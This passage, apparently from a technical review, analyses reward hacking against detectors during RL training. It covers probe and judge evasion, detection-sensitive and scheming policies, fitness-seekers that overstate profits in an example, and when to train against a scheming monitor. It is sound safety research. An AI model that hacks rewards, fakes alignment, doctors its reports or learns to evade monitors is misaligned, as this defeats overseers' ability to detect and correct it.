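The switch comes at an accuracy of 82.5%. The paper's comparison of detectors shows the same ordering, with hacking falling and coding performance improving as the simulated detectors become more accurate. The simulated 70% and 90% detectors also did as well as or better than realistic detectors of equal or higher accuracy. This fits the formula for the 90% detector, but it is weak evidence either way for the 70% detector because most runs against the realistic detectors ended in hacking.

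An earlier and smaller study by the same researchers, *Steering RL Training* (2025), is harder to reconcile with the formula. It used three seeds per condition and 200 training steps instead of 400. Only one penalized run, which used the 90% detector, ended with more than 20% hacking. None of the runs with the 70% detector did, although by the arithmetic above the reward for hacking in those runs was more than twice the reward for honesty.

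The result at 90% is surprising only if every problem is assumed to be equally hard, but the solve rate is an average, and some problems are much harder than others. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples 16 attempts at a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so a hack is scored against honest attempts at the same problem. With the 90% detector, a hack earns more on average than an honest attempt on any problem that the model solves less than 20% of the time. On a problem that the model never solves, a caught hack earns 0.5, the same as an unflagged failure, so hacking never earns less than an honest attempt. *Steering RL Training* gives this explanation for the failed run, in which hacks averaged 0.8 and wrong answers 0.5, and training reinforced the hacks. The paper calculates that deducting 4 points instead of 3 would lower the average reward for a hack to −0.10,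 but would also punish wrongly flagged work more heavily.

The good outcome at 70% is harder to explain. The formula compares long-run averages and leaves out how rarely an untrained model tries the loophole (0.09% of answers). With three runs, the outcome could also be luck.

### What accuracy leaves out

Detectors with similar accuracy can have quite different margins, because accuracy combines *d* and *f* into one number. Before training, the realistic probe was 76% accurate on the coding task. It caught 51% of hacks and flagged 9.6% of other answers, a margin of 0.41. The language-model judge, Qwen3 235B, was 86% accurate, caught 67% of hacks and flagged 3.5% of other answers, a margin of 0.64. At a solve rate of 35%, the formula requires a margin of 0.65. So the probe should fail even against a model that never learns anything about it, while under the judge, hacks should earn almost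 the same as honest attempts (1.48 versus 1.45).

The probe's failure therefore isn't by itself evidence of evasion. Its margin was about the same as the simulated 70% detector's, 0.40, and that detector did at least as well as the probe. The judge is a better test, because its margin before training was much larger than 0.40 but it did no better than the simulated detector. A fixed detection rate can't explain this. Either the model learned which hacks the judge would miss, or its hacks drifted towards those for some other reason. In both cases, *d*′ fell below the *d* the researchers had measured.

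Wong and colleagues found that the judge's accuracy dropped by 43% in the first three runs against it. When three other judges that had played no part in training scored the same runs, their accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. If two judges each caught 67% of hacks and erred independently, together they would catch 89%. These judges shared many of their mistakes, so a developer who adds a second judge should expect to catch fewer than 89%.

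GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B are the clearest example of judges that had almost the same test scores but produced different results in training. GLM 5.1 caught 67.0% of hacks and flagged 4.2% of other answers, close to Qwen3 235B's figures. The model trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for the model trained against Qwen3 235B, and it hacked less. In general, the more capable judges lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judges reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse. The researchers cautioned that they would need to test more judges before relying on the pattern.

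In every run penalized by the probe, by contrast, the model first took up hacks that the probe already missed. The model's activations changed only after hacking had become common, and the probe then gave the same text a lower score. Exploiting existing misses corresponds to a low ε, but changing the activations lowers *d*, which the formula treats as a constant. The reward signal produced this change without any direct training on the probe's output.

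The change could also occur without any hacking. In one run, a very sensitive probe flagged about 60% of answers early in training, all of them honest. Hacking never appeared, and by the end the flags had almost disappeared. But when the researchers tested the probe on a stored set of hacks, the share it caught had fallen from 89% to 48%. This decline wasn't visible in the flags or the finished answers, so a developer would have had to retest the probe on known hacks to discover it.

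Probes trained on hacks from the same coding task did better, suppressing hacking in all ten runs. In the three runs that reused the seeds from which the training examples came, the model's activations did not shift relative to the probe. In the seven runs with new seeds, they shifted about as much as they had with the ordinary probe. The shift was therefore avoided only when the probe was tailored to the exact run, which Wong and colleagues considered too expensive for most production training.

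In *Steering RL Training*, a probe of this kind appeared to reverse the usual ranking. It was 80% accurate during training and no run hacked, whereas one of the three runs with the 90% random-error detector did, for an average hacking rate of 15%. The authors thought the probe might be picking up precursors of hacking. A simpler possibility is that it caught nearly every hack, which would give it a margin of about 0.8, as good as the 90% random-error detector's. Its 80% accuracy doesn't rule this out. The probe runs contained at most three hacks each, so the accuracy figure mainly shows that the probe wrongly flagged about 20% of honest answers and gives almost no information about *d*.

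### Heavier penalties and more sensitive detectors

Wong and colleagues varied the number of points that a flag costs, setting it to half, equal to or double the 3-point reward for a correct solution. If a flag costs *F* points, hacking pays when

*F*(*d* − *f*) < 3(1 − *s*)

For the realistic probe, with the same solve rate of 35%, this gives the following payoffs.

| Points lost per flag | Hacking earns | Honest attempt earns |
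|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.74 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.97 |

Hacking stops increasing average reward at a deduction of about 4.7. The experiments agree in direction: heavier penalties suppressed hacking better, and the lightest did not reduce it at all. The researchers noticed that in those failures the model hacked without first learning to evade the detector, and was occasionally penalised. This is the indiscriminate policy, which the formula predicts when misbehaviour increases reward on average. An observer who saw only that the penalties had failed might wrongly blame evasion.

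The researchers also made the detectors more sensitive by lowering the score at which an answer is flagged. The probe's three settings were calibrated on other tasks to flag 1%, 5% and 10% of innocent answers. On the coding task, they flagged 0.8%, 9.6% and 39.7% of innocent answers and caught 13%, 51% and 88% of hacks, which gives margins of 0.12, 0.41 and 0.48. The least sensitive setting would require a deduction of 16 points to deter hacking. Going from the middle setting to the most sensitive one adds 37 percentage points to the catch rate but only 7 to the margin, because false positives rise almost as fast. The researchers found that more sensitive detectors suppressed hacking better, and they recommended a high catch rate even if it brings many false positives. The formula also predicts that more sensitivity helps, but only slightly. With a deduction of 3, it predicts that hacking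 still increases the expected reward at the most sensitive setting, yet the run in which the probe lost nearly half its catch rate used a sensitive setting and had no hacking.

To compare these variations, they defined "monitor reward dominance" as the average size of the penalty divided by the rest of the reward, over the first 20 training steps. Across runs, its correlation with hacking was −0.65, which accounts for roughly 40% of the variation in hacking. Its correlation with the shift in the probe's scores was −0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation in that shift. A more negative shift means more learned evasion, so detectors that contributed more to the reward were associated with less hacking and somewhat more evasion.

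Hacking is almost absent in the first 20 steps, so nearly all the penalties counted in this quantity must have fallen on honest work, and it mainly measures the false positive rate multiplied by the deduction. It can still predict deterrence, because a larger deduction or a more sensitive detector raises both this quantity and the expected penalty for a hack. The link with evasion also fits the ε model. Reducing the prediction error by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × *dP* per episode, so a heavier penalty strengthens the training pressure to predict the detector.

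Very heavy penalties produced a different failure. When the penalty rose in proportion to the probe's score and reached double weight, 40% of runs collapsed into answers that made no real attempt at the problem. Over the whole project this happened in 12 of 670 runs. The three-policy model has no such policy, but it is easy to add one. An answer that compiles, does nothing and attracts no flag earns 0.5, which beats an honest attempt whenever

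*Ff* > 3*s*

At the start of training, the model solved 20% of the problems. With a 6-point deduction, doing nothing would earn more reward than honest work if the probe wrongly flagged more than 10% of honest work, and it flagged 9.6%. A penalty proportional to the probe's score deducts something from nearly every answer, which favors doing nothing even more. Wong and colleagues counted these collapses as a form of hacking, reasoning that the model had learned to avoid the detector.

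All the runs used the same coefficient on the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from departing from the starting model, so they do not show how much the strength of optimization matters. Cundy and Gleave varied that coefficient in their experiments with lie detectors.

### Dropping flagged answers instead of penalizing them

Screening is an alternative in which flagged answers don't affect the model's update and receive no penalty, so *P* and ε*P* have no role. Only hacks the detector missed influence training, and each of those earned the full 3.5. Hacking therefore looks advantageous at any detection rate below 1, and a better detector only makes the updates that reinforce it less frequent.

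The results largely support this. In *Steering RL Training*, four screened runs ended with more than 20% hacking, compared with one penalized run. Screening did less damage to the model's coding because wrongly flagged work was discarded, not penalized. At equal accuracy, the advantage was 2.3 percentage points. Screening also removed the incentive for one kind of evasion. Wong and colleagues saw no shift in the model's activations relative to the probe, but the model still learned to hack through answers that the probe had always missed. Screening with a language-model judge brought no benefit.

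The formula doesn't explain why four of ten runs ended in hacking when the screening used the true labels. That detector catches every hack and has no false positives, so hacks can earn no reward. But an answer counts as a hack only if it replaces the test function and also fails to solve the problem. Answers that replaced the function and happened to be correct passed the screen and earned full reward, so the detection rate for replacing the function was much lower than 100%. Training therefore reinforced the habit of replacing the function, and a model with that habit could easily go on to produce real hacks. A penalty would have discouraged real hacks, whereas screening only left them out of the training data.

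### Easier problems and the other two tasks

The required margin, 1 − *s*, shrinks as problems get easier. Wong and colleagues built three sets of 992 coding problems, of which the untrained model solved 20%, 38% and 49%. Based on these starting rates, the detector's margin would have to exceed 0.80, 0.62 and 0.51 respectively. The Qwen3 235B judge's margin of 0.64 is too small for the hard set, barely enough for the medium one and comfortably enough for the easy one. The model did hack less on easier problems, both with and without detectors.

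The static formula's errors are in the runs without detectors. With no detector, hacking has a higher expected reward than honesty whenever an honest attempt can fail, so the formula predicts that every run will hack. All ten runs on the hard set did, but only 60% of those on the easy set did, and they began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps hardly changed the hacking rates, so a lack of training time does not seem to explain why some runs never hacked. A hack scores an average of 2.4 points more than an honest attempt on the hard set and 1.5 more on the easy set. This difference may explain the delay, but the formula predicts hacking for any positive gain. Something other than the size of the incentive must determine whether a run finds the loophole and keeps using it.

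For the medical and biography tasks, the researchers combined easier problems, more sensitive detectors, a more capable judge and, when the detector was a probe, screening. The medical task awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's wrong suggestion. Agreeing therefore earns more on average than an honest attempt whenever the model would be right less than half the time, and it started out right on about a quarter of the questions. The ordinary probe did not reduce hacking. The improved probe reduced it by 22.4 points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, but lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The improved judge reduced hacking by 23.2 points without lowering accuracy.

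The probe did worse on the biography task. Without a detector, the share of the model's claims that a fact-checker could support fell from 23% to 11% as the model added more claims. The improved judge cut hacking by 86.2 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. That probe had caught 68% of hacks in its own data but caught about 30% of those that emerged during training. If the whole difference came from the model shifting towards cases that the probe missed, the formula for *d*′ gives an ε of about 20%. The true figure could be higher, because the probe's data came from elsewhere and the new hacks may have looked different.

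The abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* on the ICML conference website states that the improved designs cut hacking from 70–100% of runs to zero. The full paper reports more cautiously that some designs returned hacking to its level before training, and that none eliminated it without some effect on performance. The evidence comes from one small model and from loopholes that the researchers could label with certainty. A larger model might predict the same detectors more accurately, which would lower ε and raise the penalty needed to deter hacking.

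## Prior weights: how likely each policy is before the penalties

The prior odds carry through training as follows:

odds after training = prior odds × (honest policy's growth / rival's growth)

where a policy's growth is the factor by which training multiplies its weight. Equal rewards make the fraction 1, as in the made-up example where the honest policy stayed 90 times as probable as the detection-sensitive one. If the rival earns more, the prior odds determine how much more it needs before it overtakes honesty.

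Theorists often express prior weights in bits. A policy with weight *p* has −log₂ *p* bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. A policy with 10 more bits than another is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable, and one with 20 more is about a million times less probable. Odds of 90 to 1 correspond to a difference of about 6.5 bits.

Weights also add up across similar policies. Suppose there is one honest policy and 1,000 detection-sensitive ones, each of which takes 10 more bits to describe. Each detection-sensitive policy has only 1/1,024 of the honest policy's weight, but together they have 1,000/1,024 of it, so the prior chance of getting one of them is almost even.

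### What a prior over networks could mean

A policy's prior weight can mean the share of parameter settings that produce it. This share could be estimated by filling a network with random parameters many times and counting how often the policy appears. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this idea in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), citing work by Chris Mingard and colleagues that treats stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, as roughly equivalent to drawing random networks and keeping those that fit the data. Mingard also describes evidence that random parameters produce simple functions more often than complicated ones. Carlsmith had not investigated these results in depth.

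Prior weight can also be based on description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that carries out the policy. By assumption, each extra bit halves the prior weight. The length depends on the programming language. Theorists often ignore this because switching languages changes any length by at most a fixed constant, but a constant of 20 bits can change the odds between two policies by a factor of about a million.

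These two meanings agree in a simple case. Suppose a network has 1,000 on-off parameters, and a policy works as long as 100 of them have particular values. The other 900 can take any values, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings produce the policy. A policy that requires particular values for 110 parameters has 2⁸⁹⁰ settings, which makes it 1,024 times rarer. The parameters of real networks may not divide so cleanly into fixed and free ones.

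The third meaning is the starting model's habits. Reinforcement learning usually begins with a language model that already favors some behaviors, and developers can measure how often each occurs. The model that Wong and colleagues trained tried the coding loophole in 0.09% of its answers before training, which corresponds to about 10 bits. However, how often one model cheats is different from the probability of getting a model that always cheats.

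Carlsmith warns against a fourth usage, in which "simpler" just means "more probable beforehand". Training then favours simple policies by definition, so an argument that starts from that claim can't show which policies training favours.

### Honest answers and predicted answers

In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compares the description lengths of two models, which correspond to Christiano's intended and instrumental policies. Both contain a world model, which produces basic statements about the situation, and a deduction step, which draws conclusions from them. They differ only in the last component. The honest component translates the question into the model's internal language, finds the answer among the conclusions and translates it back into English. The mimicking component looks for a conclusion about what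 a person would say in reply to the question and copies it out. It can treat the question as a string of characters without understanding it.

Hubinger assumes that both models fit the training data perfectly, so that only the prior separates them. Let *C* be the cost of a component in bits, *W* the world model, *D* the deduction step, *h* the honest component and *m* the mimicking one. Then

*C*(honest model) = *C*(*W*) + *C*(*D*) + *C*(*h* | *W*)

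*C*(mimicking model) = *C*(*W*) + *C*(*D*) + *C*(*m* | *W*)

The vertical bar means "given", so *C*(*h* | *W*) counts only the bits that the honest component still needs once the world model exists. The shared terms cancel, and the honest model is more probable when

*C*(*h* | *W*) < *C*(*m* | *W*)

Without a world model to draw on, the honest component costs more, because it has to specify a full mapping between the internal language and English. Everything therefore depends on how much of that cost the world model already covers. If *s*ₕ and *s*ₘ are the bits that the world model saves each component, the condition becomes

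*s*ₕ − *s*ₘ > *C*(*h*) − *C*(*m*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the honest component takes 10,000 bits to specify by itself and the mimicking one takes 200. To have the same prior weight, the honest component then has to save 9,800 bits more than the mimicking one.

| Share of the honest component's cost that the world model covers | Honest component still needs | Mimicking component still needs | More probable |
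|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 bits | 50 bits | mimicking, by 2⁵⁰ to 1 |
| 99.5% | 50 bits | 50 bits | neither |
| 99.9% | 10 bits | 50 bits | honest, by 2⁴⁰ to 1 |

A change of less than one percentage point in the share covered turns overwhelming odds for one policy into overwhelming odds for the other. Nobody knows the real quantities that precisely, so the inequality is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting which policy is more likely.

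Hubinger thought it very plausible that the world model covers the whole difference, since a model of a world with people in it has to contain a lot of information about language. He also described two ways it could fall short. The world model might represent people as collections of neurons, and then it would contain no knowledge of English in a form the honest component could reuse. Or it might represent human reasoning at a higher level, including people's mistakes. The simplest way to reuse that representation would copy the mistakes too, so the supposedly honest component would give the same wrong answers as the mimicking one.

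A commenter raised the more basic difficulty that many questions have several true answers, and choosing among them requires knowing what the asker cares about. An honest component that handles open questions well might need so much information about people that it comes close to predicting them.

Christiano proposed using the honest component to help specify the model of a human, which would offset the bits needed to specify the honest component itself. In the version Hubinger analysed, the model contains both components but leaves its model of a human unspecified. The training procedure accepts only human models that make the two components agree on the data. If this requirement determines 10,000 bits of the human model that the developer would otherwise have to specify, it offsets the 10,000 bits used to specify the honest component.

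But a rival can use the same discount to move its entire world model into the gap, replacing the agreement test with a test of whether one part of each input predicts the rest. That may save far more bits, and the rival can still mimic people. Hubinger tried to block this by testing agreement on every possible input instead of on the training data. That requires the model to determine which questions a person would understand, and a human model that understands nothing passes the test using few bits. He considered this essentially fatal to the revised version, although he thought a list of "basic" facts that doesn't refer to a human model might avoid it.

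The Alignment Research Center describes a different kind of adjustment. In its diamond example, the direct translator's answers vary more than the human simulator's, so a developer could reward answers that vary more or are harder to predict. One risk is that a system could earn this reward by varying its answers in ways unrelated to the diamond.

The detection-sensitive policy isn't necessarily longer than the honest policy, even though it can be described as the honest policy plus a check for whether anyone is watching. A program that aims for a high score might be shorter than one that specifies honesty, and it would produce the exceptions to honesty without listing them. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* rejects a similar claim, that a system which pursues goals of its own must be more complex than a plain predictor because it needs a world model and something extra, on the grounds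 that there is no known way to prove such a bound.

### Simple goals and extra reasoning

Carlsmith studies schemers, AI systems that perform well in training because they expect this to bring them power later, which they want for some goal that extends beyond the episode. Almost any long-term goal could motivate this behaviour, whereas a system that performs well because it wants what its developers want, or because it wants reward, needs one fairly specific goal. If training favours simple goals, it may therefore favour schemers, because the simplest of their many possible goals may be simpler than honesty or reward.

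Carlsmith accepts that this gives schemers some advantage and tries to estimate its size. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up about a million parameters at most, so a schemer that left honesty out of its goal would save no more than a millionth of the network. This overestimates the saving, because a schemer still has to understand honesty to fake it and reward to obtain it. It can save only the parameters needed to turn a concept it already has into a goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network.

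If simplicity matters because spare parameters can earn reward elsewhere, which is the mechanism Carlsmith finds most convincing, then saving fifty parameters makes a negligible difference. But if training halves a network's prior weight for every extra bit, as a description-length prior assumes, saving 50 bits favors the simpler network by about 10¹⁵ to 1. Carlsmith doubts that training selects so hard for simplicity that it ignores everything else. If it did, he points out, a model trained only to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximize hydrogen because that happened to be the simplest long-term goal to specify.

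Schemers also have to do extra reasoning. They have to work out that performing well in training serves their goal, keep checking whether it is time to act on that goal without falling for a trap, and cover up any sabotage they commit in the meantime. Carlsmith compares them to a murderer asked about the night of the crime, who has to invent a story and keep it consistent, whereas an innocent person can just remember.

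As a rough estimate, he supposes a network can carry out up to 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If the schemer uses ten of these to decide to play along with training, it loses 0.1% of the computation it could have spent on the task. His generous estimate of the simplicity advantage was 0.0001% of the parameters, a thousand times smaller as a fraction. He guesses that the extra reasoning hurts the schemer more than its simpler goal helps, but he adds that larger influences, such as how much written reasoning the developer allows or when training stops, could easily swamp both effects. A model might also store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it every time, which would reduce the extra computation.

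Carlsmith also has a more speculative argument against schemers. He imagines two equally able people stacking bricks in a desert for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other is waiting for a payment that will fund an unrelated passion. Carlsmith would bet on the first, because tastes and rules of thumb about the work itself may be more useful than a distant reason for doing it. He puts little weight on this argument.

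A merely detection-sensitive agent needs much less extra reasoning than a schemer. In the company example, it only has to tell coding from accounting, which it must do anyway to do the work. It would need a substantial amount of the extra reasoning Carlsmith describes only if the reviewer's blind spots were hard to recognise, or if it had plans beyond the next score.

### The dispute over counting arguments

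The claim that most possible goals would lead to scheming is a counting argument. Carlsmith distinguishes a strict version of the argument from a hazy one, which is the version he finds persuasive. In the strict version, there are more schemers than non-schemers among high-scoring models, so training will probably produce a schemer. In the hazy version, there only seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, and the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something rules it out.

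Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked both versions of the counting argument in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They showed that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million such problems, and the number of ways to assign answers to them has more than 430 million digits. Almost all the assignments that get the 992 training problems right do very badly on the others, yet trained networks generalize. Networks that fail to generalize do exist. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately found networks that fit the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. These lay close to the path of ordinary training, which ended at a network with 98.5% accuracy.

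Belrose and Pope criticise the principle of indifference, the rule that possible outcomes deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. The result depends on how one divides up the outcomes, and anything gets a 50% chance if the options are that it happens or that it doesn't. They also doubt that a network has a separate slot for its goal that training could fill at random. In their view, people describe a system as having a goal when its behaviour fits that description, so the behaviour comes first. They put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less, which is about 10 bits or more against it.

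Commenters on the AI Optimists essay defended a weighted count. Hubinger argued that the addition example should count parameter settings instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to many more settings, as in the example with 1,000 on-off parameters, so a count of settings predicts that networks generalize. Another commenter described counting and simplicity as two ways of looking at the same thing. The weakness of this defence is that it depends on the weights. If some policies are vastly more probable than others, knowing how many there are of each kind is little help until someone has estimated the weights.

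Carlsmith answered differently. He agreed that, before anyone had trained large networks, hazy reasoning would have led people to give substantial weight to overfitting (fitting the training data without generalizing), but he didn't think this would have been unreasonable. Learning that networks don't overfit is evidence against schemers only if some property both favours networks that generalize and disfavours schemers. Behaving consistently on new data isn't obviously such a property, because a schemer pursues the same goal during training and afterwards.

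Belrose and Pope suggest that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it can get away with something. They also think that long chains of if-then reasoning are hard for deep networks, which behave like collections of shallower ones. These arguments are better than the parody because they concern the networks that training finds. They give less reason to rule out an agent that cheats on accounts but not on code, since those inputs differ a great deal and the agent needs no subtle signal to tell them apart.

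The same discussion considered an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this, even though countless strange policies would also have fitted the new data. The fix worked because going right and collecting the coin earned different scores whenever the coin moved. The honest and detection-sensitive policies differ in the episodes that the detector misses, where the score is either the same for both or higher for the detection-sensitive policy, so more training of the same kind can't supply evidence that favors the honest one.

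*counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) describes the general form of a counting argument as an inference from "there are many more Xs than Ys" to "we are much more likely to get Xs", when there is no strong reason to expect Ys. Most of the disagreement is about whether there is such a reason, which depends on what people know about training rather than on the size of the count.

### Motives that selection can't separate

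Mallen and Shlegeris instead start with what training selects and reach the question of priors from there. Their behavioural selection model is a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. A cognitive pattern influences the system's actions, and the actions have results, such as passed tests, that bring reward. Reward leads training to reinforce the pattern, which gives the pattern influence over what the system does in deployment. That influence has long-run consequences, such as power. A pattern is fit to the extent that its actions cause it to have influence in deployment.

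*Fitness-Seekers*, by Mallen at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, develops the model further and groups the fittest motives by where their aims lie on the graph. Here is that grouping applied to the ten episodes.

| Motive | Aim | Reason to overstate the profits | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | reward, or being selected | it raises the score | +4 |
| Schemer | something that influence in deployment would make possible | a higher score makes that influence more likely | +4 |
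| Patchwork | several narrow things that happen to score well | flattering accounts are one of them | +4 |
| Honest | the task as the company intended it | none | 0 |

Selection disfavours the honest motive here but doesn't distinguish among the other three, which are all detection-sensitive and all write careful code and doctor the accounts. Which of the three training produces depends on what Mallen calls implicit priors, meaning anything else about a motive that makes training more likely to produce it. If the reviewer also audited the accounts, selection would favour all four motives equally, and the honest motive's chances would depend on the same priors.

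Mallen argues that fitness-seekers and schemers each have one goal that applies everywhere, so training reinforces it in every kind of task, whereas a patchwork needs a suitable habit for each. A schemer also needs to reason that it should pursue selection only as long as this serves its long-term goal. Training never uses that condition, so it might disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. Hubinger has cited his own experiments as evidence against the general idea that training removes deceptive reasoning. He and his colleagues trained models to reason deceptively and then put them through safety training, which removed the reasoning from small models but not from large ones. Critics replied that the researchers had installed the deception directly, so its persistence is weak evidence about reasoning that a model develops to serve some other goal.

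Fitness-seekers also come in several kinds that are hard to tell apart in training. One kind wants reward for the whole episode. Another wants only the return on its current action (the sum of later rewards, with distant ones counting for less). These two behave identically when the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as is standard for language models. A third kind, the influence-seeker, wants to be the system that developers deploy and would sacrifice reward for it.

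These kinds of system should behave differently in what Redwood Research calls an honest test. Developers truthfully offer the system control of its own training process inside a sealed environment and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A system that cares only about reward on the current episode, like Karnofsky's score-seeking system, should accept, even if it knows that the developers will remove it afterwards. An influence-seeker or schemer should decline. The test depends on the system believing the offer, and if a developer trains against bad results, the system may only learn not to believe such offers. Mallen expects repeated training against visible reward-seeking to make the harder-to-notice motives more likely, because those motives remain compatible with the training.

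The model leaves out the effect of a system's own reflection. Mallen compares this effect to that of culture, which accounts for much of human motivation that natural selection among our ancestors doesn't explain. AI systems that share memories, communicate with other copies or control their own learning could change their motives during deployment. Even a correct prior and a correct account of selection would then predict only the motives a system has when it leaves training.

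### Evidence about the prior odds

The starting model's habits are easiest to measure, because developers can sample its answers before reinforcement learning begins. To estimate the odds between whole policies, they would have to train many copies on tasks where the detector misses nothing, so that the honest and detection-sensitive policies score the same, and then test each copy on a task the detector can't check. If none of ten copies misbehaved, the true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Showing that it was below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without misbehavior. That is feasible for a very small model but not for a large one, and results from a small model may not apply to a large one.

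Audits kept out of training can also give the developer direct evidence that a detection-sensitive policy won, if the model behaves well wherever the training detector works but misbehaves where only the audit can detect it. When honest and detection-sensitive policies earned equal reward, this counts in favour of a low prior on honesty. If undetected misbehaviour earned extra reward, however, the developer can't use the audit to separate the effect of the prior from the effect of the reward.

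A detection-sensitive policy has a higher prior weight if the model has already learned from its pretraining text how reviewers work and what they tend to overlook, because predicting the reviewers then takes few extra bits.

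## Removing the detectable cases: the aligned, weak and strong schemer model

Prior odds compare only two policies. If training eliminates a third, its probability goes to the other two, so an evasive policy can become more likely even though its odds against the honest policy stay the same. The Alignment Forum post *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* centers on this effect.

In this toy model, a developer's monitor detects scheming in an AI model's actions, written reasoning or activations. Leaving the scheming in place may be unsafe, but training it away may only favour versions of the model whose scheming the monitor can't detect. The developer can only train on the flagged examples or leave them alone. Ideally they would first study the evidence and fix whatever in training caused the scheming, but the author assumes they have already tried that or have run out of time.

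There are three kinds of model that training might produce:

- An aligned model (A) behaves as its developers want and does not deceive them.
- A weak schemer (W) is misaligned, and the monitor detects its scheming at least some of the time.
- A strong schemer (S) is misaligned and schemes in ways that evade the monitor.

The aligned model, weak schemer and strong schemer correspond roughly to the honest policy, the indiscriminate policy and a detection-sensitive policy that almost never misjudges the detector. The arithmetic is the same whether the strong schemer has long-term plans or only habits that happen to produce the same behavior.

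Suppose the prior weights are 0.3 for A, 0.6 for W and 0.1 for S, and that training removes every weak schemer and does nothing else. The remaining weights add up to 0.4, so after rescaling, the probability of an aligned model is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and that of a strong schemer is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

Without the monitor in the training loop, 100 training runs from different starting points would produce 30 aligned models, 60 weak schemers and 10 strong schemers. With the monitor, they produce 75 aligned models and 25 strong schemers. Of the 60 runs that would have produced weak schemers, 45 produce aligned models instead and 15 produce strong schemers, which the monitor can't detect.

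The chance of getting a schemer of either kind has fallen from 70% to 25%, but the chance of getting a strong one has risen from 10% to 25%. The author cares mainly about existential risk and treats strong schemers as its main source, and so concludes that on these assumptions a developer should almost never train against a scheming monitor.

### The generalization coefficient

The perfect filter leaves out the main hope for this kind of training, that penalizing a model for many kinds of scheming will make it less inclined to scheme at all. To represent this effect, the author defines *Q* as the probability of an aligned model divided by the probability of a strong schemer. The generalization coefficient *R* is *Q* after training against the monitor divided by *Q* without that training.

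If *R* = 1, training removes weak schemers and leaves the odds between aligned models and strong schemers unchanged. If *R* is above 1, training favours aligned models, perhaps because the monitor reads activations, which are hard to game. If *R* is below 1, training favours strong schemers, perhaps because it rewards whatever fools the monitor. *R* plays the same role as the growth ratio in the earlier formula for odds after training. In the ten-episode example, the unpunished gains made the growth ratio 1/16.

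How large must *R* be for training to make a strong schemer less likely? Let *a*, *w* and *s* be the prior weights of the three classes, and let *a*′ and *s*′ be the weights of A and S after training.

1. The three classes cover every case, so *a* + *w* + *s* = 1.
2. Training removes the weak schemers, so *a*′ + *s*′ = 1.
3. By the definition of *R*, *a*′/*s*′ = *Ra*/*s*.
4. Combining lines 2 and 3 gives *s*′ = *s*/(*Ra* + *s*).
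5. Therefore *s*′ ≤ *s* exactly when *Ra* + *s* ≥ 1.
6. Replacing the 1 with *a* + *w* + *s* and cancelling *s* gives *Ra* ≥ *a* + *w*.
7. Dividing by *a* gives the author's condition:

*R* ≥ 1 + *w*/*a*

An *R* slightly above 1 is therefore not enough to keep the strong schemers from gaining weight. Removing the weak schemers frees up a weight of *w*, all of which has to go to the aligned models. With the priors above, the threshold for *R* is 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3.

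| *R* | Aligned after training | Strong schemer after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% |
| 9 | 96% | 4% |

The author gets these priors from a hypothetical developer with several checkpoints (saved versions of a model) trained in roughly the same way, such as rejected release candidates. The developer runs each checkpoint on a batch of situations from deployment, and the monitor catches about 60% of the checkpoints scheming. The rest could be aligned or strong schemers. The author assumes that strong scheming is less than 10% likely at this capability level, which leaves at least 30% for aligned models. Training is then acceptable if *R* is at least 3. The author sees little evidence that training would generalize that well, so abstains.

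The 10% probability of strong scheming is a judgement about something the monitor can't detect, and the threshold is sensitive to it. If strong scheming were 1% likely, the threshold would be about 2.5. If it were 30% likely, the threshold would be 7. The measured 60% may also be rough, because few companies have many comparable checkpoints. If it came from six checkpoints out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for *w* would run from about 26% to 88%. With strong scheming still at 10%, the threshold would be 1.4 at the low end of that interval and 45 at the high end.

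### Why frequent detections call for caution

The threshold rises with *w*, so the more often the monitor catches checkpoints scheming, the better training has to generalize. The numbers below are for strong scheming fixed at 10%.

| Checkpoints caught scheming | Aligned | *R* needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | 1.06 |
| 30% | 60% | 1.5 |
| 60% | 30% | 3 |
| 80% | 10% | 9 |

The author admits that this is counterintuitive, since more examples of bad behaviour should make it clearer to the model what the developers object to. The author replies that the same examples also make it clearer which failures the monitor can detect.

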